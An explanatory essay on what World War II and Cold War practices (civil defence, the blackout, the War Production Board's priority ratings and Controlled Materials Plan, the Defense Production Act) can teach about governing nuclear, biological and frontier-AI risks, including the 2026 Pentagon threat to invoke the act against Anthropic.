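# Lessons from World War II and the Cold War for Managing Catastrophic Technological Risk

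## What is being borrowed from 1939–1991, and how can one tell whether it fits?

Catastrophic technological risk is the chance that a technology, through war, misuse or accident, kills people or breaks societies on a national scale or larger. Between 1939 and 1991, during the Second World War and the Cold War, governments created laws, plans and institutions to survive it. They took control of private factories, secretly developed the atomic bomb, evacuated children from cities, dug shelters, threatened each other with nuclear retaliation and eventually signed treaties and allowed inspections.

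Politicians, companies and researchers now borrow practices from World War II and the Cold War to deal with engineered pathogens, advanced artificial intelligence and a renewed nuclear rivalry. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, lists some of the models borrowed for AI: an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons; a government programme like the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb; and a research network like CERN, the European physics laboratory. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) starts from President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on atomic energy and argues for federal AI rules. In *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), Signore Galilei looks for guidance on superintelligent AI in the Baruch Plan,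 an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, but is unsure which of its lessons matter most. A government can copy an institution fairly easily, but whether the copy works depends on features of the old danger that may be missing from the new one.

### What governments did, and when

When Britain went to war in September 1939, it had already planned the evacuation of children and put steel shelters in back gardens, and its street lights were out. Such measures are called civil defence, which protects the population from attack through warning, shelter, evacuation and stockpiles. Governments also took control of industry in those years. In early 1942, the US government stopped the production of private cars and converted the factories to war work. The Defense Production Act of 1950, still in use, descends from those wartime powers.

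The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus, in December 1938. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) reports that all five major powers in the war then tried to build an atomic bomb. Only the American project, which Britain joined as a junior partner, produced one before the war ended. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021) dates the project's start to October 1941 and its first test to July 1945, three weeks before the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

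The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and by 1953 both it and the United States had exploded thermonuclear weapons, which are far more powerful. Each came to rely on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening harm that would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) traces the period using the Doomsday Clock, with which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. The clock was set at two minutes to midnight in 1953 and seventeen minutes to midnight in 1991.

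Agreements on nuclear weapons came late, after talks on international control failed in 1946. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) dates the founding of the IAEA to 1957, a partial ban on nuclear tests to 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty to 1968 (23 years after Hiroshima), and a regime for missile exports to 1987. A treaty against biological weapons came in 1972, after the nuclear one. People who cite "nuclear governance" as a success are therefore referring mostly to the second and third decades of the technology, when two governments held nearly all of the weapons and everybody knew roughly what they could do.

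### Three present dangers

People now want to use these tools against three dangers: nuclear war, engineered pathogens (microbes altered to spread or kill more effectively) and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day). These dangers differ in ways that matter for controlling them.

| | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogens | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the technology | Nine states | University, company and state laboratories | Mostly private companies |
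| What it is made of | Enriched uranium or plutonium, warheads, missiles | Microbes, DNA sequences, laboratory equipment and skill | Chips, code and model weights (the numbers a model has learned) |
| How fast it changes | Slowly; old designs still count | In jumps, when a new tool arrives | Within months |

The second row probably matters most. The American uranium bomb took about ten tonnes of natural uranium, by Ord's figures, and separating out the usable part took the largest industrial effort yet made. By contrast, a pathogen can be grown from a sample, and model weights can be copied like any other file.

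Biology also shows that a field can quickly outgrow its own rules. In the 1970s, scientists around the world voluntarily paused certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, and about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on terms for resuming. Vermeer counts this as a success. In 2018, a Chinese scientist claimed to have made the first babies with edited genomes, using a tool that was about five years old. The work violated Chinese regulations, and other researchers knew about it and did not stop him. Neither episode concerned weapons, but the second took place in a larger field with cheaper methods and less agreement.

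The sources disagree about how high the barriers to developing AI are. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that they are lower than for nuclear technology, while Vermeer lists an extremely high threshold of technology and expertise as something the two share. Both may be right, because building a frontier model is a very different task from copying a finished one. A policy aimed at building models may therefore do nothing about copying them.

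### How historical analogies mislead

The early nuclear age happened only once, which Zaidi and Dafoe call the n=1 problem. One large shock to the decision-makers could have changed the course of events, so the outcome alone proves little. They suggest studying how officials took in information, formed beliefs and chose strategies, because the episode contains many observations of each. Ord partly addresses the problem for the bomb's development by comparing the five powers that attempted it in the same years, since their different results show which obstacles were hard. Historians can't make a similar comparison for the Cold War, because there was no other such standoff in which deterrence or treaties were absent.

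Writers who lack a counterfactual often use a forecast instead. President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever built them, and Vermeer counts this difference among the clear successes of nuclear governance. Beard and Bronson estimate that up to 56 states may at some time have had the capability to start a weapons programme. This evidence is suggestive, but Kennedy's fear does not measure what would have happened without the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some of the 56 states may never have wanted a bomb.

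The record also comes from survivors. Beard and Bronson cite a 2013 estimate that put the odds of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 at 61 per cent, though they doubt that anyone can yet say what the chances were. If the true figure was anywhere near that, the practices of the period look better than they deserve, because few historians would have been left to record their failure. Zaidi and Dafoe concentrate on the United States because historians have written much less about the Soviet side, which is a weakness in a study of why two governments failed to agree.

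The choice of precedent also depends on who makes it. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, repeats the political scientist Robert Jervis's explanations that leaders prefer an analogy because they lived through the event, because it marked their generation, or because it was the last war. Sometimes leaders choose an analogy to persuade others. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, wanted American support for the use of force, so he told Eisenhower that Egypt's seizure of the canal resembled Hitler's opening moves in the 1930s.

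In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) argues that leaders use analogies to make decisions, not only to justify decisions they have already made, and that they often use them poorly. From interviews with senior officials and declassified documents, he concludes that three analogies, Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu (the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954), can account for the American choices in Vietnam in 1965. Sincere use of a bad analogy is more worrying than cynical use, because a leader who believes the analogy does not know that it is bad.

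In their book *Thinking in Time*, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed a method for judging whether a precedent fits. According to Silberzahn & Jones' *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011), the decision maker writes down, for each of several precedents, its likenesses to the present case, then the differences, then what follows from both. The precedents need to be of different kinds. Those that President Truman recalled when he considered Korea in 1950 all carry the same moral. They were the Manchurian incident of 1931–32, Italy's aggression against Ethiopia in 1935 and Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938, according to a passage of the book quoted by The Good Men Project.

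### What researchers do with the nuclear precedent

Hatz's review shows how far scholars of AI follow such advice. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work, then followed up reference lists. The 43 works she included are mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defines broadly enough to include the whole Cold War. She excluded works that hardly engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

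These works fall into four problem areas. The first group studies the early years of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at control. The second deals with security and strategy: arms races, deterrence and limits on key inputs. The third covers international institutions and agreements. An "IAEA for AI" comes up constantly in this group, although most of the works that discuss it stress its limits. The fourth and newest group looks at domestic safety regulation and borrows from the licensing, liability and incident reporting of nuclear power plants. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic, which makes sense because a regulator backed by a single legislature has an easier job than a negotiator who needs a rival's agreement.

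Hatz sets out the objections that critics of the whole comparison usually raise. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Software is intangible and hard to detect, and companies do much of the research. Governments do not agree on the risks as they did after Hiroshima, and the technology is developing quickly and unpredictably. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, add that a country either has the bomb or does not, and that even an old, crude one changes its strategic standing, whereas advantage in AI comes by degrees. Zaidi and Dafoe had similarly observed that the value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state has a secure second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a surprise attack, and they saw no obvious plateau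 of that kind for AI.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without close similarity, and she finds three such uses. It supplies concepts, as when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues rework mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a standoff in which each power could sabotage the other's AI projects. It supplies warnings about what will not work, which come from the differences between the domains. It also makes bold proposals respectable, because serious people once put equally bold ones to presidents and prime ministers.

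All of this seems right, within limits. The sample does favor Hatz's view, since the selection criteria would have excluded a critic who dismissed the comparison in general terms without working through a nuclear case or recommending anything. The third use is also weak evidence, because the fact that statesmen once discussed an idea shows only that they can discuss it. And none of the three uses is much help to an official who must found the agency or draft the order. That official wants a template, and Hatz grants that transferring a policy directly requires a closer resemblance between the cases than her three uses do.

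### The conditions for transfer

Others have tried to define closeness. For arms control, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reduce it to desirability, which weighs a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, and feasibility, meaning the social and political factors that let an agreement hold. Vermeer compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering by features such as the cost of entry and whether there are physical assets that a regulator can control. He concludes that nuclear-style international governance may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and rests on assets that can be monitored.

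A test for the practices of 1939–1991 can build on both. It starts with whether a practice worked in its own time, and why. The reason matters because a practice may be worth trying again if it failed through bad luck or bad timing, and may not be if it succeeded through luck. The rest of the test is five questions about the new danger. They set out the conditions for transfer, which are the features of the original danger that the new one must share for the practice to work again.

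1. Does the new danger pose the same problem?
2. Does the state hold the technology?
3. Can inspectors see and count the thing that they are supposed to control?
4. Is there enough warning to act?
5. Is there an identifiable opponent whom one can deter or bargain with?

The second question is what means a government has to control the technology. States controlled and funded nuclear technology in its first decades. A government can classify the work of a laboratory it owns or order the work to stop, but it needs a statute, a contract or persuasion when a company owns the laboratory.

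American export restrictions on strong encryption show what can happen when the answer to the third question is no. Vermeer judges that they probably slowed the worldwide spread of encryption, but the motivated users who most worried the security agencies still got it. American software firms lost business to foreign rivals. The deliberately weak "export-grade" versions left holes in other systems, including one that researchers found in a radio standard for the emergency services as late as 2023. People trying to stop more states or groups from getting nuclear weapons could watch for fissile material, test explosions and missiles. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. Hatz reports that Girish Sastry and colleagues favour controls on chips but caution that a chip gives off no radiation to detect and that the release of trained model weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

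Warning time can mean two things. One is the time between the first sign of an attack and its arrival, which was hours for a Cold War bomber fleet and is about half an hour for an intercontinental missile. The other is the time between learning that a technology is possible and having to deal with it. For the atomic bomb, that was six and a half years, from Hahn's discovery of fission to the first test, and most of that period was wartime.

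Poison gas in the Second World War, which Paul Scharre discusses in *Army of None* (2018), excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, is a good case for the fifth question. Germany and Britain did not use gas against each other, since each could answer in kind. Japan used it in small amounts against China, which had none. Fear of retaliation restrained Germany and Britain, helped by a rule ("no gas") so simple that neither side could misread it. A threat of retaliation can't deter a laboratory accident, because no enemy causes it, and may not deter someone from releasing a pathogen deliberately, because investigators may never find out who did it.

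The five answers cannot be combined into a single score because different practices depend on different conditions, although all of them depend on the answer to the first question. Deterrence requires an opponent, and inspection requires something to count. A shelter requires warning but works the same regardless of who dropped the bomb.

### A worked example: the blackout

When war broke out in September 1939, British regulations put out the street lights and dimmed headlamps and traffic signals. The aim, as the BFI notes in its introduction to a government safety film of the period, was to make it harder for enemy aircraft to find their targets.

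Road deaths rose as soon as the blackout began. In Hansard (1939), the record of debates in Parliament, the minister of transport, Captain Wallace, gives 1,130 road deaths for September 1939, against 554 for September 1938. The National Archives' *Notes for a debate on road accidents* (1940) show that 564 of October's 919 deaths and 896 of December's 1,156 came in the hours of darkness. Some of that increase would come in any winter, when the nights lengthen. But by January Wallace was counting 4,123 deaths since the outbreak of war, against 2,494 in the same period a year earlier, with pedestrian deaths up 117 per cent. Evening Post's *Safety on the Road* (1940) reports him saying that the death rate was lowest at full moon, which is hard to explain except by darkness.

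UK Parliament's *Look out in the blackout* quotes the King's surgeon, who complained in 1939 that the Luftwaffe could "kill 600 British citizens a month without ever taking to the air". His figure fits the first month of the war, when road deaths rose by 576. Over the first fifteen months, 3,141 more people died on the roads than in the fifteen months before, according to Hull Daily Mail's *11,424 Deaths Since War Started* (1940). That is an increase of about 210 a month, even with petrol rationing keeping some cars off the road.

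Dove Publishing's *Blackout blunder* (2012) relays the historian A. D. Harvey's view that thinner traffic policing and the withdrawal of safety publicity, rather than darkness, caused the rise in road casualties, since the casualty rate slowed in 1942 and 1943 while the blackout was still in force. Rationing also complicates that comparison. Harvey may be right that better policing could have lowered the toll, but policing does not explain why casualties varied with moonlight, and darkness explains more of the first winter's rise.

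It is harder to say whether the blackout worked. Wallace told the House that any lives saved on the roads by relaxing it had to be weighed against heavier casualties from air raids, and that experiments with dimmer street lighting had failed to conceal targets. One member replied that half the street lamps in Paris were lit every night. Nobody could measure how many air-raid casualties the blackout prevented, because Britain left no comparable city lit as a control and there was hardly any bombing in those first months. Road deaths were recorded month by month, but the case that the blackout saved lives rests on a plausible argument about what a bomber crew could see.

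Guided missiles removed that argument. German bombers were already following radio beams to their targets in 1940, and the V-2 rockets that hit London from September 1944 had no crew. A modern ballistic missile measures its own motion with gyroscopes and accelerometers and steers for coordinates set before launch. With a nuclear warhead, it does not need to find a particular factory or dock.

A blackout would save nobody from such a missile, even though it passes most of the tests for a precedent that fits. States hold the missiles, any warden can see and count the lamps, half an hour is long enough to switch them off, and the opponent is known. The blackout fails because the problem has changed, since the missile does not need light to find its target. A defender of the precedent could describe it more loosely, as denying an attacker the information he needs to aim. That principle still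 holds, and missile submarines depend on it, but it does not help a town council decide what to do about its street lamps.

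## Can a government still direct industry as it did in 1942?

Governments can still use mobilisation laws to direct private industry, materials and labour in an emergency. One such law is the US Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950. Since 2020, American presidents have used the DPA for vaccines, missiles and natural gas, and in February 2026 the Defense Secretary threatened to use it against an AI company.

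Historians disagree about how much government powers to direct industry contributed to the surge in aircraft and ship production after 1942, and the system that seemed best in theory was introduced late. Calls for a "wartime mobilisation" against a new danger usually assume that these powers caused the surge.

### Bans, orders and ratings

Congress gave President Roosevelt his wartime powers in two steps. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the First War Powers Act, of December 1941, let him reorganise the executive branch, and the Second, of March 1942, let him allocate resources for national defence. On 16 January 1942, between the two acts, he created the War Production Board and gave its chairman, Donald Nelson, general direction of war production. Nelson had been the chief merchandising executive at the retailer Sears. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996)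 describes four earlier bodies that Roosevelt had set up since August 1939, including one in which Nelson was both the superior and the subordinate of the same man.

According to Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, the board could compel any producer to accept a war order and could requisition property. It seldom had to use these powers, because firms knew it had them. Most often, Nelson simply told firms to stop making less important things. The last private car of the war left the production line on 10 February 1942, and orders in February and May stopped firms from making more than 400 civilian products that used iron and steel.

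Car makers that could no longer sell cars had a strong reason to want war contracts. The industry made 455,522 of the country's 812,615 wartime aircraft engines, four-fifths of its tanks and tank parts, and all of the army's trucks. International Silver, which had made tableware, produced surgical instruments, automatic rifles and petrol bombs. These firms had never sold such goods, but other people already knew how to make them. Ford, for example, built bombers at its Willow Run factory to a design by Consolidated Aircraft.

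The board used priority ratings, inherited from its predecessors, to decide who got materials first. Officials graded each war contract A, B or C, with ten numbered bands within each letter, and manufacturers had to fill higher-graded orders first. The term "rated order" still means a government order that a firm must fill before its other orders.

The ratings soon lost their effect. Officials gave A-1s freely because nobody could blame them for late deliveries on contracts they had rated A-1. Main contractors, who could rate their orders to subcontractors, did the same. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added new grades above those. Landon-Lane and Rockoff call this "priorities inflation".

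Creating a new top rating doesn't help for long. Suppose the mills can make 100 tons of steel in a month, and thirteen customers each hold a top-rated order for ten tons, or 130 tons in all. A mill manager can't tell from the ratings which 30 tons to leave out. If he fills the oldest orders first, the three newest customers get nothing, even if their work is the most urgent. If he shares the steel equally, each customer gets about 7.7 tons for a job that needs ten, and nobody finishes. The government can create a higher rating for the urgent jobs, but then every customer has a reason to ask for it. Once all thirteen have it, the manager again can't tell which orders to fill first.

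Much the same happened with valves, motors and other components. According to *Full Tide of War*, part of the US government's history of its war administration, a manufacturer with more top-rated orders than he could fill had to fill them in order of date. The navy might therefore receive electrical equipment for ships it would not launch for another year, while the army waited for an urgent order. Inspectors found that some shipyards held steel they could not use for eighteen months, while the navy badly needed escort vessels to fight submarines.

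In January 1942, the board found that the services' programmes for the year totalled about $60 billion, while its experts thought the economy could produce $40 billion at most. Ranking orders could not fix an excess this large, so the programmes had to be cut. Under pressure from the board, the army's programme for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, with a small rise in between. The services also estimated their needs poorly. One of their joint boards put the copper requirement for an army of four million at 25,000 tons over two years, when the real figure was nearly a million tons.

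### Dividing the metal

The board first tried to replace ratings with the Production Requirements Plan, under which each factory reported its contracts and stocks, and Washington decided how much material the factory could buy. The reports showed large excess inventories, but the board did not have the staff to run thousands of factories centrally. Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the board from the military side, then developed the Controlled Materials Plan with help from British advisers who already allocated steel at home. He announced it on 2 November 1942, and it took effect partly in April 1943 and fully in July.

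The plan covered only steel, copper and aluminium. The "claimant agencies" included the army, the navy and the Maritime Commission, which built merchant ships. There were seven agencies at first and fourteen by the time the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) described the system. Every quarter, they told the board how much of each metal their programmes needed. The board compared the requests with the expected supply, and its Requirements Committee gave each agency an allotment. The agency then had to cut its programme to fit. It divided its metal among its main contractors, who passed shares to their subcontractors. An allotment number travelled with each order until it reached a mill. Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both.

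In the example of the 100 tons, the same requests might now come out like this:

| Claimant | Tons requested | Tons allotted |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 60 | 46 |
| Navy | 45 | 35 |
| Merchant shipping | 25 | 19 |
| Total | 130 | 100 |

The mill manager no longer has to judge whose work is urgent, because there should be enough metal to fill every numbered order he receives. The army's officers decide which 14 tons' worth of tanks to postpone, since they are better placed to choose than the mill or the board, and they cannot take the navy's steel instead. According to the published outline, *Controlled Materials Plan*, the board kept accounts so that no agency could overdraw its allotment.

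In practice, the board did not limit allotments to the expected supply. For the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5 per cent more than the estimated supply of 15.4 million. The board allotted about 16.7 million, which was 85 per cent of the request but still nearly 9 per cent more than the estimated supply. It may have wanted to keep the mills under pressure. It could also allot more steel than it expected to be available because agencies and contractors regularly failed to use their full allotments.

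Controlling three metals was enough to steer much of the economy, because an agency that had to build fewer ships also needed fewer welders and less paint. But a shipyard could have all its steel and still lack valves, and the plan had no way to direct valves to the right ship. The board had to add a separate system for scheduling component production, and in February 1944 it dropped part of that system because the paperwork had become unworkable.

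### Where the output came from

American factories built 3,100 aircraft in 1937 and nearly 100,000 in 1944. According to Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization*, the United States at its peak in late 1943 and early 1944 produced almost as many munitions as its allies and enemies combined. Military spending took roughly two-fifths of national output at the time. Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt, in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, call the 1940–44 expansion of industrial production the largest in American history.

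The American mobilization began in a slump. By the usual count, about one worker in seven was still unemployed in 1940, so a good part of the early growth came from putting idle people and factories back to work. A country with full employment would have to take those workers from other jobs.

Many historians have credited the Controlled Materials Plan with raising munitions output, which grew from $31.6 billion in 1942, before the plan, to $56.4 billion in 1943, when it took effect. Landon-Lane and Rockoff show that comparing whole years is misleading, because munitions production had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak on the board's monthly index when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. Copper production had peaked the month before, and aluminium peaked that October. Landon-Lane and Rockoff also tested each series for changes in trend. Growth in most of them sped up around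 January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Only ammunition sped up in between, in February 1943, before the plan had begun.

The unused tickets also suggest that steel was no longer desperately short, because contractors would otherwise have used every ton they were entitled to. Landon-Lane and Rockoff also reject the idea that the plan was the high point of central planning. The earlier system had tried to manage many more materials, factory by factory, while Eberstadt's plan left most of those decisions to the agencies and their contractors.

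They suggest that profit, rather than planning, drove the mobilisation. The government offered prices that made war work very profitable, often covered contractors' costs whatever they turned out to be, and financed new factories. Corporate profits after tax rose by about 40 per cent between 1939 and 1942. Alcoa, the aluminium company, had been slow to expand before the war, but it tripled its production between 1941 and 1943 once the government offered contracts with good profits and little risk. On this view, much of the early delay was simply the time it took to build factories.

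The timing is strong evidence that the Controlled Materials Plan mattered little, but it is weak evidence about the other controls. The acceleration of January 1942 coincided with the declaration of war, a rush of contracts, the creation of the War Production Board and the end of car production, and no statistical test can separate their effects. Supply and demand also did not balance by themselves. The board forced the services to cut their programmes in late 1942, which was a central decision even if the plan came too late to matter much. Spending and production bans probably caused most of the early acceleration, and cutting impossible programmes probably stopped the services from obstructing one another.

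Economic historians also disagree about how mobilisation affected efficiency. Alexander Field argues that it lowered productivity in American manufacturing. Firms had to learn to make unfamiliar goods during shortages, and much of what they learned was of little use to them after 1945. The older view is that war production taught American industry to work better, and some evidence supports it. In the Maritime Commission's shipyards, output per hour of labour fell at first and then rose steadily from late 1942, mainly because the yards built long runs of the same ship.

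Both sides may be describing the same events, since a shipyard that starts from a low level can improve very quickly while manufacturing as a whole still gets less from its workers and machines than it did before the war. The economist Simon Kuznets estimated that war industries in early 1943 were only about 75 per cent as efficient as comparable peacetime industries had been in 1939. A government that converts its industry quickly should therefore expect to lose efficiency, and should be fairly sure it wants the goods.

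### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) during the Korean War, and the government used it to divide aluminium, copper and other materials between military and civilian producers. The DPA now has three titles in effect, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

- Title I covers priorities and allocations. The President can make firms accept government orders and fill them ahead of others, and can allocate materials, services and facilities.
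- Title III covers money. The government can lend, guarantee loans, subsidise production, or promise to buy goods so that a firm dares to build the factory.
- Title VII contains the definitions, lets the government gather information from firms, and lets competing firms make voluntary agreements with the government to work on a shared problem.

The Pentagon routinely places rated orders, and they seem to work as long as most orders are unrated. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that defence contractors suffered less than other firms during the shortages of steel, aluminium and electronic components in 1973 and early 1974 because their orders had priority. It recommended that Congress consider extending priority to other programmes of vital national interest, such as energy. The experience of 1941 suggests some caution, since priority helps each programme less as more programmes receive it.

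COVID-19 gave the Defense Production Act (DPA) its largest civilian test. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration used it to prioritize vaccine-related contracts and to pay producers of medical supplies to expand. Congress provided $11 billion for these purposes in two laws. Vaccine development was handled by Operation Warp Speed, a crash programme. The DPA could help manufacturers get the supplies they needed to make a vaccine in quantity.

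The best-known order came in March 2020, when President Trump told his health secretary to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators. The company was already preparing to build them with Ventec, a small firm that had a working design, so it is unclear how much the order added. The project did resemble 1942 in that a car maker with a workforce and suppliers took on a machine that another company already knew how to make.

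Some members of Congress complained at the time that the administration was too slow to use the act. Warren Davidson, who chairs the House subcommittee responsible for it, also said at a hearing in August 2025 that waiting for a crisis had produced a delayed and not always well thought-out response, according to Ankura's *5 Key Takeaways From The House Financial Services Committee Hearing* (2025). A rating can take effect at once, but it only changes who gets the existing masks. Making more masks requires machines and workers, and money for those does the most good if it is spent before the emergency.

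### Can the government order a product that a firm does not sell?

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and warned that he would invoke the DPA unless Amodei accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. The company's contract barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those limits, but in January Hegseth had directed that all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

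Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes the powers that Hegseth might have used. The government has a well-established right to have its orders filled first for a product that the company already sells, but this right did not help in the dispute because the Pentagon had access. The government would have needed the broader Title I powers to compel a firm to accept a contract and to allocate services on whatever conditions the President thinks necessary. Presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, and courts have not settled how far it goes.

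The answer may depend on what counts as the product. If the Pentagon wanted Claude without the contractual limits, it could argue that the model was the same and only the terms of sale had changed. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the service and that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is decisive, though the breadth of the allocation power favors the government.

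A demand that Anthropic retrain the model to remove its safety training would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some federal agencies hold that the act lets them order goods a company doesn't ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to give them that power. The regulations partly support him, since they let a firm reject a rated order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Forced retraining would also raise the question of whether the Constitution protects a company's choices in training a model as speech.

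The War Production Board compelled firms to make new things without much of this argument, but the country was at war, the board had already shut down much of the firms' ordinary business, and the contracts were profitable. The firms also had existing drawings to work from. Retraining a model to new specifications is research and development with an uncertain result. An unwilling company's engineers would have to do it, and the government would find it hard to tell poor work from an honest failure.

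Hegseth may not have needed a strong legal case. Rozenshtein notes that a credible threat can change a company's behaviour without any order, and Nelson's board relied on such threats in 1942. Hegseth's threat was hard to reconcile with another he had made, to treat Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", because an order under Title I presupposes that the country badly needs the product.

An earlier use of the DPA on AI was much milder. President Biden relied on Title VII in an executive order, since rescinded, that required AI companies to report on their training runs, their safety tests and how they protected their model weights. Required reporting had also been useful in wartime. The 1942 plan that required factory reports failed, but the board learned from those reports where the metal was.

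### Missiles, gas and a narrower Title I

Most recent uses of the act have relied on money and cooperation. In June 2026, Trump authorised the Defense Secretary to form voluntary agreements with munitions firms, as CBS News reported in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. By one estimate, the war against Iran had used up more than half of the American stock of four critical munitions. Hegseth denied that there was a crisis, although he had told Congress in April that replacing the munitions could take "months to years".

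These agreements let rival companies work together in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. Roosevelt's petroleum coordinator made a similar arrangement with the Justice Department before Pearl Harbor so that oil companies could plan supplies together. The new agreements are a sensible use of the Defense Production Act, since the firms know how to make missiles and can tell the government what is holding up production. But preparing the agreements took nine months, and only then could any of the firms' problems be solved.

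The energy uses stretch the idea of defence further. The Biden administration used Title III for clean energy technologies, over the objections of some members of Congress. In April 2026 Trump used it for natural gas transmission, processing and storage, among other things. A further determination, which Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) summarises, calls petroleum production, refining and logistics essential to national defence and waives some of the act's requirements to speed up support. Successive governments have labelled most of what they favour essential to defence, much as officials once gave most contracts an A-1 rating. The damage is smaller now, because subsidising a gas terminal costs money but does not delay orders for missiles.

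A bill in the House, H.R. 7688, would restrict the President's power to direct industry and loosen the limits on spending. The President could use the priority powers in Title I only during a national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. He would still have to find, as he does now, that the material is scarce and essential and that he cannot otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Under Title III, the bill would raise the cap on what the act's fund can carry over, from $750 million to $2 billion. It would also let the government spend more than a set sum on purchases and subsidies for a single shortage without an act of Congress.

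The limit on Title I may restrain the President less than it appears to, because he declares national emergencies himself. It could hinder routine defence purchasing, which uses ratings in ordinary times, more than it would hinder a president determined to coerce a company. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching one.

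Meanwhile, Congress has been renewing the act only for short periods. Most of its powers lapsed after Congress missed the deadline of 30 September 2025. Congress then revived them for a year and later extended them to 11 December 2026, when the government's temporary funding also runs out. At the end of October, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) expected Congress either to handle the many deadlines that fall on that day in one large package or to postpone some of them again. H.R. 7688 would extend the act to September 2031. The length of the renewal matters little for a rated order, but a company considering building a factory because the government has promised to buy from it will want the law to last longer than a few weeks.

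### Slower dangers, and products that do not exist

Some climate campaigners have asked for a mobilisation on the scale of the Second World War. In *Is wartime mobilisation a suitable policy model for rapid national climate mitigation?* (2013), Laurence Delina and Mark Diesendorf examined how several countries had restructured their economies during the war and what a government could reuse to replace its energy system quickly. They found useful models in wartime finance and labour management, but also severe limits. Wartime governments bypassed much of the democratic process, and the public is unlikely to unite behind such measures when the danger is less obvious than an enemy army.

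American experience before Pearl Harbor supports their doubt. From 1939 Roosevelt could see the war coming, but he moved slowly towards controlling industry until the war arrived. Business was reluctant to build munitions plants that might never be needed, and workers and manufacturers wanted to profit from the recovery in civilian trade. The government did not begin to cut car production until the second half of 1941. A mobilisation against a slow danger would need the political support that existed in 1942, but under conditions like those of 1940. The financial tools worked at least partly in those conditions, and the gold-rush explanation of the war economy suggests that they can achieve a great deal.

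The powers over materials suit a different problem, a shortage of goods that manufacturers already know how to make. In a pandemic, these goods include masks, syringes and an approved vaccine. Priority ratings are enough when only a few buyers have priority, but when nearly everyone has a good claim, the government has to divide the supply, as Eberstadt did, and tell each claimant how much it must do without.

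Advanced AI chips are probably the closest modern equivalent of the controlled metals. Inspectors can count them, and many projects need the same ones. A government that wanted more computing power for defence, medicine or safety research could put those orders first or allot each field a share. Claimants would need to know roughly how much they required, and the copper estimates of 1941 show that they may not. The government could also restrict supplies to uses it thought dangerous, as it did with steel for civilian goods in 1942. The DPA's allocation power comes closest to authorising such restrictions, but the US government has made little use of it for seventy years.

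A priority rating gives a buyer a place in the queue for a product, so it cannot help a government obtain something that nobody can yet make, such as a vaccine against a new pathogen or a reliable method of controlling a very capable AI system. An allotment can deliver chips and laboratory equipment to the people trying to develop it. Loans, subsidies and purchase commitments can pay for the attempt and for a factory that is ready if they succeed. Compulsion adds very little, because a company cannot obey an order to produce something it does not know how to make.

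## Does a crash research programme make a dangerous technology safer?

When nobody yet knows how to make something, a government can try to get it early with a crash programme, which spends far more than an orderly project would and starts each stage before finishing the last. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, which produced two kinds of atomic bomb in under three years. Politicians now attach its name to almost any research they want done quickly. Some want to develop a dangerous technology before an enemy does, and others want a defence against one. The methods are similar, but developing a weapon faster affects safety very differently from developing a vaccine faster.

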